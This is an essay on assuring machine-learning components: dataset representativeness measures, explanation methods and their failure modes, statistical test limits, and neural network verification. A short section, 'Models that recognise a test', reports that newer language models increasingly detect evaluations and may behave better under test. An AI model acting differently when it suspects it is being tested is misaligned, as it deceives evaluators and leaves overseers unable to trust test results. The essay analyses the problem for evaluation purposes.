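Stefani and colleagues rate a divergence below 0.15 and a V below 0.20 as good or better, and describe these limits as guidance. They first require that every category (or "bin") contain at least one case. For the two aircraft systems, they published these results:

| Quantity | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.038 | 0.168 |
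| Vertical: own climb or descent rate | 64.35% | 1.551 | 0.236 |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Horizontal: distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Horizontal: bearing | 99.41% | 1.116 | 0.278 |
| Horizontal: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.160 | 0.556 |
| Horizontal: speed of the other aircraft | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

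Four of the eight quantities pass. Relative altitude shows how a dataset can have good coverage but the wrong proportions. The data cover 93% of the altitude range, but most lie within 500 feet of the aircraft's own altitude, while the target spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. The target itself may be wrong. Stefani and colleagues assumed a broad bell curve because they lacked operational records, and they concede that real encounters cluster at small differences in altitude.

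The values of V do not match the stated formula. For the vertical system's time to closest approach, a V of 0.0013 and at most 1.97 million rows imply a chi-square of 3.3 or less. Stefani and colleagues report that the test rejected, but with 100 bins it would reject only if chi-square exceeded about 123. An extra division by the number of bins would explain much of the discrepancy. In that case, the V for distance would be about 0.21 and would no longer count as good. The bin counts and the divergence are stronger evidence than V.

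The two measures disagree on the invented dataset. V is 0.30, which counts as poor, but the divergence (with natural logarithms) is 0.14, which counts as good, although nine-tenths of the expected night images are missing. For rarer conditions, neither measure reveals such a shortage. If night scenes made up 1% of driving and 0.1% of the images, V would be 0.09 and the divergence 0.01, both in the best band. These measures add up the mismatch over the whole dataset, so a rare condition contributes little however dangerous it is. Stefani and colleagues suggest stricter limits for conditions that matter more for safety. Engineers would also need to set a minimum number of cases for each rare condition.

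### Checking combinations of conditions

A dataset can have the right proportion of each condition and still lack a combination of them. Suppose a corrected dataset of 10,000 images has the intended 1,000 night scenes and 1,000 rainy ones. If rain is equally likely by day and by night, 100 images should show rain at night. But even if all the rainy images were from the daytime, separate tests of light and weather would still give a perfect score.

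The number of combinations grows very fast with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with five values each have almost 10 million full combinations, far more than anyone could film. But there are only 1,125 pairs of values from different conditions, so checking pairs is feasible, and European aviation guidance anticipates it. Stefani and colleagues tested each quantity separately and left the pairs to a companion paper.

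Wiesbrock tries to model the combinations directly. He starts from an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain and their properties, and adds the probability of each kind of situation. Nobody could write down all these probabilities by hand, so the modeller specifies how common each property is on its own and describes the dependencies in simple terms, for example that faster railway lines tend to have gentler curves. An algorithm then works out the probabilities of the combinations. Engineers can use the finished model to draw test cases, to reweight old test results, or to check whether a labelled sample of the training data fits the domain.

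So far, Wiesbrock has demonstrated this on a simplified railway, with weather, signals, a station, a wood, a train and cars on two crossing roads. The model produced plausible simulated scenes. However, Wiesbrock assumes that many of the probabilities are uniform and omits dependencies between the vehicles, such as drivers slowing down near a crossing. Wiesbrock leaves a full trial on an AI system, and a comparison with conventional testing, for later. The example shows that such a model can be built and maintained, but not yet that it improves a safety decision.

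### Conditions that nobody labelled

The chi-square test detected the shortage of night images because someone had labelled each image as day or night. Suppose the manufacturer replaces 900 day images with night images, all from lit streets. The dataset now has exactly 1,000 night scenes, and the statistic falls to 0. But the dataset still has no images of unlit roads at night, and the test can't detect that gap unless someone also labels the street lighting.

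Wiesbrock's rule for how finely to divide the domain addresses this problem in principle. Engineers should keep splitting a category until the system is equally likely to fail on any case within it. Lit and unlit streets would then need separate categories if the detector does worse on unlit ones. But engineers would have to know the failure rates before choosing the categories, and Wiesbrock admits that such a systematic division is hardly possible in practice.

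Parthasarathy and Johansson (2020), in *Does the dataset meet your expectations?*, propose a way to check whether an image dataset is varied enough without labelling the images. They worked with drawings of circles and squares and wanted a wide range of sizes, positions and brightness. They generated artificial drawings across that range and showed them to a classifier trained on the real dataset. They took unusual uncertainty about a drawing as a sign that the dataset had few like it. To check the method, they measured the real drawings automatically and found that most were large, bright and centred. The best classifiers separated missing kinds of drawing from familiar ones with a score of about 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

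Using a simulator saves the cost of labelling, but someone still has to choose what to vary. If the simulator has no setting for street lighting, people could not use it to discover that unlit streets are missing from the data. Simple drawings are also much easier to simulate than traffic.

The problem is more serious when the images can vary more. Delseny and colleagues contrast road scenes with a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms, which all show the same part of the body and were taken under a strict procedure. The main sources of variation in the mammograms, such as age and genetics, are known, so engineers can account for them when sampling. Delseny and colleagues consider this approach futile for video of an open environment unless the operational design domain is severely restricted. They also suggest comparing new inputs with the training data, because a marked difference is a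 sign that the training data may not be representative.

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for EASA, identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. The consortium tried academic methods and commercial tools on tables and images. None could isolate the effect of even a few factors, and all needed careful analysis by experts.

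### Whether training data must be representative too

Delseny and colleagues could not agree on which datasets need to be representative. Some would require it only of the test set, because the test score is used to demonstrate that the system complies. If the test set matches the conditions of use, the score is a fair estimate of performance in use no matter how engineers trained the model, so they can fill the training set with rare and difficult scenes.

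The white paper calls this idea "still very controversial" and gives two reasons against it. Engineers might discover only at the end that their training data were weak, which would make the project more expensive, and they would lose one level of verification. Wiesbrock, too, wants both sets to be complete and representative, because a model trained on unbalanced data will make systematic errors.

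Much of this disagreement arises because "representative" has two meanings. A test set needs the right proportions, or known weights, because it is used to estimate an average, while a training set mainly needs coverage. If the manufacturer raised the share of night scenes in its training set to 50%, the set would no longer match how often the car drives at night, but the detector would probably become better at night.

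Proportions still matter in training. If half the training images contain a pedestrian but only one scene in 50 does when the model is in use, the model will tend to overestimate the chance that a pedestrian is present. Engineers can correct for this, but only if they know both proportions.

The proposal to check only the test set also assumes that the test set is representative. Chasalow and Levy point out that splitting the recordings at random makes the test set representative only of those recordings. Checking the training data against an outside target would have given the invented manufacturer a second chance to notice the shortage of night scenes.

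Even a test set with perfect proportions is a weak safeguard against rare dangers. A scene that occurs once in 100,000 will probably be missing from a test set of 10,000, so engineers cannot tell from the score that the training set lacked it too. They need to include such scenes deliberately in both sets.

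## Explanation methods and the ways they fail

Besides checking the data and the test score, engineers can examine the trained model to find out what its outputs depend on. Most methods for doing this explain one output at a time, such as a detector's decision that an image contains a pedestrian.

### Local surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a separate surrogate around each input that someone wants to explain. They called the method LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). For an image, it has five steps:

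1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, greying out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Choose at most K patches, and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which of them are visible.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. A large positive coefficient for the patch that contains a person's head means that the detector's score tends to rise when the head is visible. Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

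L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model, x the original image and z an altered copy. The list z′ records which patches are visible in z, and πₓ(z) is the weight given to z. The term Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates, and for images it rules out any that use more than K patches.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to models in a method called SHAP, treating the features as players and the output as the winnings. Let v(S) be the output the model is expected to give when only the features in the set S are known. The score of feature i is its average contribution over all the sets it could join:

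φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

Suppose a detector's output depends on two patches, a head and a pair of legs. It outputs 0.9 with both visible, 0.5 with only the head, 0.3 with only the legs and 0.1 with neither. The head adds 0.4 on its own and 0.6 if the legs are already visible, so its score is the average, 0.5. The legs add 0.2 on their own and 0.4 if the head is already visible, so their score is 0.3. The two scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the output with both patches visible and the output with neither.

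Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores sum to the model's output, measured from a baseline. Second, a missing feature scores 0. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination with other features, its score does not fall. The proof assumes that "missing" is already defined, but a detector needs a value for every pixel. A common shortcut is to fill in missing features with values from other examples, as if the features were independent.

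### Gradients, concepts and training examples

A gradient measures how much the output changes when one input value changes slightly. Calculating it for every pixel produces a heat map, which researchers call a saliency map. But a gradient can be 0 for a feature that matters. If a detector's score rises with the brightness of a reflective vest and then levels off, the gradient at full brightness is 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the real input:

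IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

LIME, SHAP and gradient methods are all forms of feature attribution, which means they score parts of the input. Concept-based methods instead test for an idea people recognise. In the method that *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes, an analyst collects examples of a concept, such as striped textures, along with random examples. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by the activity they produce in one layer of the network. The direction that separates them represents the concept, and the analyst can measure whether moving the layer's activity in that direction raises the output.

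Other methods rank training examples by influence, which is how much an output would change if engineers retrained the model without that example. Measuring this directly for 10,000 images would take 10,000 training runs, so practical methods estimate it, often from gradients. If a detector misses a wheelchair user, the top-ranked images might include some in which annotators failed to label wheelchair users. Small influences are hard to measure because retraining with a different random seed also changes the output.

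### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the behaviour of the model it explains. LIME's loss L measures the mismatch, but its size depends on the weights and the range of outputs. Dividing it by the variation in the model's own outputs gives a score that is easier to interpret:

Fidelity = 1 − Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the model's weighted average output over the copies. A perfect imitation scores 1, and a surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0.

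With equal weights for simplicity, the best linear surrogate for the two-patch detector starts at 0.05 and adds 0.5 for the head and 0.3 for the legs.

| Visible patches | Detector | Surrogate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and legs | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.0025 |
| Head only | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |
| Legs only | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.0025 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The errors add up to 0.01 and the variation in the detector's outputs adds up to 0.35, so the fidelity is about 0.97. A different detector might output 0.9 when exactly one patch is visible and 0.1 otherwise. The best linear surrogate for that detector predicts 0.5 every time and gives both patches a coefficient of 0. Its fidelity is 0, even though the detector depends entirely on those patches.

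For yes-or-no outputs, engineers can measure fidelity by counting how often the surrogate and the model agree. If they agree on 930 of 1,000 images, fidelity is 93%. Fidelity does not measure whether either is right, since a surrogate that matches all the model's outputs, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity. The figure also applies only to the inputs compared, and because it is an average, it can hide differences in fidelity between groups such as day and night scenes.

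### What "the explanation failed" can mean

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) divides explanation failures into system failures and user failures. System failures include contradictory explanations and misleading ones, which come from a wrong prediction or an unfaithful explanation method. User failures occur when an explanation has the wrong format for the user's question, conflicts with an expert's knowledge, or triggers a cognitive bias.

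For assurance, it is more useful to separate faults in the explanation from faults in the model. If a detector misses a pedestrian and the explanation accurately shows why, the explanation has succeeded, whereas Bove and colleagues would count the wrong prediction as an explanation failure. It also helps to add a category to theirs for cases in which no short explanation exists. They acknowledge that an explanation that surprises an expert may not be a failure, and the last row of this table lists such cases as possible faults in the model.

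| What happened | Possible cause in the method | Possible cause in the model | Possible cause in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation misreports the model | It tests the model on unrealistic inputs, or ignores what the model learned | Features interact in ways the explanation cannot express | Features are strongly correlated |
| It changes under trivial changes of settings | Random sampling, or an arbitrary baseline | The output changes abruptly near the input | Too few examples to pin down the model's behaviour there |
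| Methods disagree | They define importance differently | Features interact | Features are strongly correlated |
| No short explanation exists | The explanation's vocabulary lacks the right concept | The model is needlessly complicated | The real relation is complicated, or the labels are noisy |
| The user misreads it | The presentation invites a wrong conclusion | The model behaves less simply than the user assumes | The user does not know which features are correlated |
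| It accurately shows something an expert rejects | None | The model relies on the wrong thing | A spurious correlation or labelling error |

### Queries unlike the training data

Many methods change part of an input and watch what the model does. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's error grows. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records sex would test the model on pregnant men. The training data contains no such cases, so the model has to extrapolate.

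They demonstrate the effect with simulated data in which the outcome depends on one feature, x₁, but not on a second feature, x₂, that is strongly correlated with x₁. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) learned roughly the right relation where it had data. In the empty regions, where one feature is high and the other low, its predictions depended on both. Shuffling x₂ moved many test points into those regions and made x₂ look important. In a larger simulation with ten features, random forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three others with exactly the same effect. Linear models ranked the features correctly because they apply the same slope everywhere.

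The importance score was misleading about the forest's behaviour on real inputs because it accurately reflected the forest's response to x₂ in the empty regions, where inputs are impossible. LIME has the same weakness when it greys out patches, since no training image contains a pedestrian whose head is covered by a grey block. The earlier experiments by D'Amour and colleagues suggest that two detectors with the same test score could respond very differently to such an image.

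Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model without the feature, or shuffling it only in ways that respect its relation to the others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) develop the second idea in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They convert the values to a bell-curve scale, which keeps the results within the observed range, then predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part left unexplained. They prove that the new points follow the same distribution as the real ones if a particular statistical model (a Gaussian copula) describes how the features depend on one another, which is a strong assumption for camera images. Unlike the score from unrestricted shuffling, the resulting score measures only what a feature adds to the others, so two near-duplicates would both score close to 0.

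Cickovic and Serafino (2026) tested how much correlation between features affects explanation methods. They reported the results in *Explainability in machine learning*, a Bank of England staff blog post from June that gives their own views. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies. Over 500 repetitions with independent features, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true weights. With correlated features, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and in some runs the agreement was negative. The correlations were realistic and mostly weak, with a median size of about 0.20.

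These results are good evidence against using such rankings to infer what causes outcomes in the world. They are weaker evidence that the methods describe models incorrectly, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. If a model relies on a variable correlated with the true cause instead of the cause itself, an accurate explanation will rank that variable highly, and their test will count this as an error.

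### Sanity checks

An explanation can also look convincing while depending little on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) propose two tests for this. The first replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The second trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of the properly trained network. If a map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned.

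Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. The maps from the two failed methods stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained model.

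After randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed completely. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the object's shape appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned. An engineer who judged these maps by eye could easily mistake one from a useless network for a real explanation.

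In 2021, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* reported that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave gradients unmodified responded to randomised parameters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the parameter test to a newer kind of image network, designed to be easier to interpret, and finds low rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test does not establish that, because a map can change with the parameters and still highlight the wrong regions.

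### Unstable and conflicting explanations

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same image can give different coefficients. Taking more copies reduces this variation. Other settings, such as the baseline in integrated gradients, have no obviously right value. A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly 0, because the pixel does not differ from the baseline. A person in black clothing at night would therefore seem not to matter, even if the detector relied strongly on the dark silhouette. A white baseline could give those same pixels high scores.

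Instability can also come from the model. If a detector's output changes abruptly between two nearly identical images, a faithful explanation should change too. Bove and colleagues note that some researchers respond by training smoother models, which removes the cause in this case but would not help when the instability comes from random sampling.

Explanation methods can disagree even when each works correctly. Suppose a model uses only x₁, x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, and the model's output is 0.9 when its average output is 0.5. One version of SHAP fills in missing features as if they were independent, and gives x₁ a score of 0.4 and x₂ a score of 0. Another version infers missing features from the known ones. Knowing x₂ is then as good as knowing x₁, so each scores 0.2. The first version shows which features the model uses, while the second shows which features help predict its output.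 In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, including the baseline and the meaning of a missing feature, and propose that researchers report these choices.

Explanations can also conflict when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. If two features carry the same information, two training runs may produce equally good models that rely on different features. A faithful ranking would then reverse between the models, so keeping the ranking stable requires treating the features as tied. A computer proof checker has confirmed the argument. Caraker and colleagues also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public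 datasets.

Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and report ties. This suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter in general. But a car runs one model, and its manufacturer needs to know which features that model relies on, even if another training run would have produced a model that relies on different ones.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what anyone can conclude from attribution scores about how a model would respond to a changed input. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

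- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline set of inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose an engineer wants to use the scores to decide whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. The sensitivity of this test is the chance, in the worst case, that it flags a model that does respond. Its specificity is the chance, again in the worst case, that it clears a model that does not. The theorem states that

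specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. A test that is sure to flag at least 90% of the time when it should can't be sure to clear an innocent model more than 10% of the time.

For example, in a model with one feature, completeness forces the feature's score to equal the output minus the average output. If both are 0.6, the score is 0, whether the output is rising, falling or flat at that point. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, with more features, changing a model's behaviour far from the input can produce any score without changing its behaviour near the input.

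The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input, with some baseline values outside the range of interest. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with simple bends elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods work. It also allows the two properties to occur together, although Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe it as ruling this out.

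Because the theorem concerns the worst case, real models might still behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attribution scores could predict if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and which direction of change in the feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about heat maps that people read region by region.

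Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly. To find out whether it responds to a watermark, an engineer can change the watermark many times and watch the output. The researchers calculate that if changing ten pixels by 5% changes the output by 1%, about 20,000 queries would detect the effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

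In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the negative results to more kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's output alone leaves possible. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Any finite number of such explanations is also uninformative. But gradients become informative if the function's steepness and the rate at which its slope changes have known limits, and SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth is limited.

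These proofs cover only tabular data and certain conclusions, so an explanation may still be a useful clue in debugging. But they imply that an attribution score used in a safety case needs a separate guarantee about how simple or smooth the model is. Some explanations come with their own guarantee. A rule that fixes the output for every input it covers is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, but a rule with exceptions is not. Verified explanations provide this kind of guarantee by proof.

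### When no short explanation exists

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple. The detector that responded when exactly one of two patches was visible had no good linear explanation, but one sentence could describe it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) similarly shows that scores for groups of features can capture some very simple functions that scores for single features cannot. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains image classifications by selecting patches, and no selection can explain this label, because the tone belongs to the whole image.

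A better method would help in these cases, but in others every accurate description is long. A detector that recognises half-hidden pedestrians may depend on thousands of combinations of shape, shadow and background, either because the task requires it or because the model has fitted noise in its labels. Engineers can try richer kinds of explanation and measure how long each must be to reach a given fidelity. If none is short, a short explanation might still exist in a vocabulary they have not tried.

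### Misreadings and accurate explanations of faulty models

Readers can still misinterpret an accurate score. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. A pedestrian at the average distance from the camera therefore gets a score of 0 for distance, even if distance affects the detector strongly. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who made this mistake, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the survival results. Bove and colleagues report evidence that people trust a system more when it gives an explanation, good or bad, and find longer explanations more plausible.

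Sometimes an explanation is accurate and the reader understands it, but it reveals a fault in the model and its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it correctly classified 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

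When an expert objects to an explanation, the model may be wrong, or the explanation may have revealed a real pattern that the expert did not know about. Before deciding which, engineers should check that the explanation is accurate, for example by deleting the word "Posting" from a message and running the classifier again.

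## Verification by testing and by proof

Engineers can verify a model by running it on examples and counting the errors, or by proving that it has a stated property for every input in some region.

### When the training and test data share a bias

Suppose the invented pedestrian detector errs on 0.5% of day images and 20% of night images. Its overall error rate depends on how many of the images show night scenes:

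| | Night scenes | Errors by day | Errors by night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1% | 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.495% | 0.01 × 20% = 0.2% | about 0.7% |
| Operation | 10% | 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.45% | 0.10 × 20% = 2% | 2.45% |

The manufacturer would report an error rate of 0.7%, but drivers would experience one three and a half times as high. A larger test set with the same proportions of images would not fix this. With 100,000 images, the engineers could put the error rate between 0.64% and 0.75% with 95% confidence, but they would still be estimating the rate for the test set's mix of images rather than the rate on the road.

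*Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, calls for test data that are separate from the training data and sufficiently cover the operating conditions. The invented test set is separate and contains night scenes, so an inspector could pass it on both counts. The chi-square test would reveal the shortage of night scenes only if someone compared the test set with outside figures such as traffic records.

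Scoring day and night separately is a better safeguard. The engineers could then weight the two error rates by the true shares of day and night driving to get 2.45%. But a test set of 2,000 images would include only 20 night scenes. Four errors among them would be consistent with a night error rate from about 6% to 44%, so the engineers would know they had a problem but not how large it was.

### What a run of successes shows

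Engineers sometimes test a system many times without seeing a single failure. If the true error rate is p, the chance that N independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After N successes, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below

3/N

If a system makes no errors on 3,000 test images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for the most critical aircraft functions, engineers would need three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years.

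The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Suppose an improved detector never errs by day but still errs on 20% of night images, giving it an error rate of 0.2% on the test set and 2% on the road. It has a 55% chance of making no errors on 300 test images, in which case the engineers would conclude that its error rate was below 1%, half the true figure. If 10% of the test images showed night scenes, as on the road, the chance of making no errors would be only about 1 in 430.

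Tests that depend on one another cause a similar problem. If 3,000 images come from 100 journeys, and the detector tends to succeed or fail on a whole journey, the images provide evidence closer to that of 100 independent tests than 3,000. The limit is then about 3%.

Learning theory offers a bound that starts from the error on the training data. As Delseny and colleagues present it, with probability at least 1 − η, the error in use is no more than the training error plus δ, where

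δ ≤ C₁ √(VC / N) + C₂ √(log(1/η) / N)

Here N is the number of training examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures the flexibility of a class of models as the largest number of examples it can fit regardless of their labels. For a deep network, the white paper uses a VC of 10⁵ and a target δ of about 10⁻⁵. Without the constants, √(10⁵/N) equals 10⁻⁵ when N is 10¹⁵, so the manufacturer would need a million billion images.

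The 3/N rule would require only 300,000 failure-free tests for the same figure. It requires fewer because it applies to one finished model, while the learning-theory bound has to hold for every model that training might have produced. Delseny and colleagues call their approach "theoretically correct but practically intractable", although researchers have proved tighter bounds in some cases. Both calculations assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the cases in use, so the manufacturer could not have used either to discover the problem with night driving.

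### Models that recognise a test

A test of a large language model can be unrepresentative even if its tasks exactly match those in use, because the model may behave differently if it detects the test. In 2026, both outside evaluators and developers reported that the outputs of newer models more often stated that they were being tested, or showed other signs that the models had detected it. When a model detects a test, evaluators have to rule out the possibility that this changed its behaviour.

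If a model behaves better under test, its test results come from the wrong population. The cue that triggers the better behavior is common in testing and rare in use, so this is a form of covariate shift. If every test contains such a cue, evaluators can't correct the shift by reweighting the results, because they have none from cases without one. A thousand successes would then limit the failure rate only for situations that look like tests.

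### What a neural network verifier decides

Even a perfect sample leaves almost all possible inputs untested, whereas a proof can cover every input in a region. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network verifier as taking a network, a precondition that defines the inputs of interest, and a postcondition that usually describes the behaviour to rule out. The verifier decides whether any input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition. If so, it returns such an input as a counterexample; if not, the network never shows that behaviour on those inputs.

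One example is a tiny network with two inputs. An engineer wants to know whether its output stays below 25 when neither input is negative. That condition on the inputs is the precondition, and the postcondition is a violation, an output of at least 25. The inputs 1 and 3 give an output of 26, so the verifier can return them as a counterexample.

Most verification research concerns a property called local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x if no small change to x alters its decision:

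for every x′, if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, then class(x′) = class(x)

The number ε is the largest change allowed in any one feature. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, all the pixels can change at once, each by up to 5% of the range. Testing can't cover every combination of these changes. In an image of 1,000 pixels, trying only three values for each pixel would take about 10⁴⁷⁷ tests.

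A verifier instead calculates limits on what the network can output. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the usual method, branch and bound. The verifier finds a lower limit on the chosen class's lead over its closest rival. If this limit is above 0, the decision cannot change. If the limit is too loose to tell, the verifier splits the problem into cases and repeats the calculation for each.

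A small example shows why splitting helps. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and the chosen class leads by

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. If the verifier treats the two units as independent, it can show only that the lead is at least −0.5, which is too weak to complete the proof. It then checks positive and negative values of x separately. In each case one of the units outputs 0, so the lead is at least 0.5, which completes the proof.

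A network with n such units can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. In practice, engineers set a time limit, and the verifier returns "unknown" if it reaches that limit.

### Choosing the property and the region

A detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image would lead to deaths, yet it is locally robust at every input and for every ε. Local robustness requires only that the decision stay the same, so a detector that misses a person in a dark coat can be proved to miss them consistently.

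The usefulness of a proof depends as much on the region of inputs it covers as on the property it establishes. A proof for small changes to a daytime image does not cover the same street at night, because most of the pixels differ by more than ε. Even if the manufacturer proved local robustness for all 9,900 of its day images, the proofs would not cover unlit roads.

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, set out what a proof of correctness requires. Someone must define the states of the world that matter and the observation process, which determines what images each state can produce. The state then supplies the right answer for each image. They demonstrated this with a simulated road and a network that estimates a camera's position from an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The camera could move about two metres to either side of the centreline and turn up to 60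 degrees each way. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the possible camera positions into small tiles.
2. Find the range of right answers within each tile.
3. Work out a region that contains every image the camera could take from that tile.
4. Use a verifier to find the range of the network's outputs over that region.
5. Compare the two ranges to get the largest possible error.

For example, if the true offset in a tile lies between 10 and 11 and the network's output lies between 9.8 and 11.3, the error cannot exceed 1.3. Yang and Rinard obtained such a limit for every image the simulated camera could take.

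Their world contains a flat road, three painted lines and an empty sky. Each further parameter, such as the height of the sun, multiplies the number of tiles. With 100 steps per parameter, two parameters need 10,000 tiles and five need 10 billion. There is also a specification problem, because nobody has an observation process that covers everything a pedestrian might look like. Engineers could use a simulator, but the proof would then cover only simulated pedestrians.

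Amir, Maayan and colleagues choose a property that can be checked without knowing the right answers. They train several networks for the same task and use a verifier to find the largest difference between each pair's outputs anywhere in the input domain. They then discard the quarter of the networks that disagree most with the others, and repeat. They reason that networks tend to make different mistakes, so those that agree on unfamiliar inputs are probably right. The method selected networks that generalised well on three control problems, including Internet congestion control, and on simple arithmetic.

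This is a sensible way to deal with underspecification, since it compares models that training alone does not distinguish. It is much less effective against a bias in training data that all the networks share. If every network were trained only on data from lit streets, they might all miss the same people on unlit ones, and a proof that the networks agree would be falsely reassuring.

### The scale of current tools

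Verification researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks vary greatly in size:

| Task | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
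| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
| Classifying small photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Classifying larger photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

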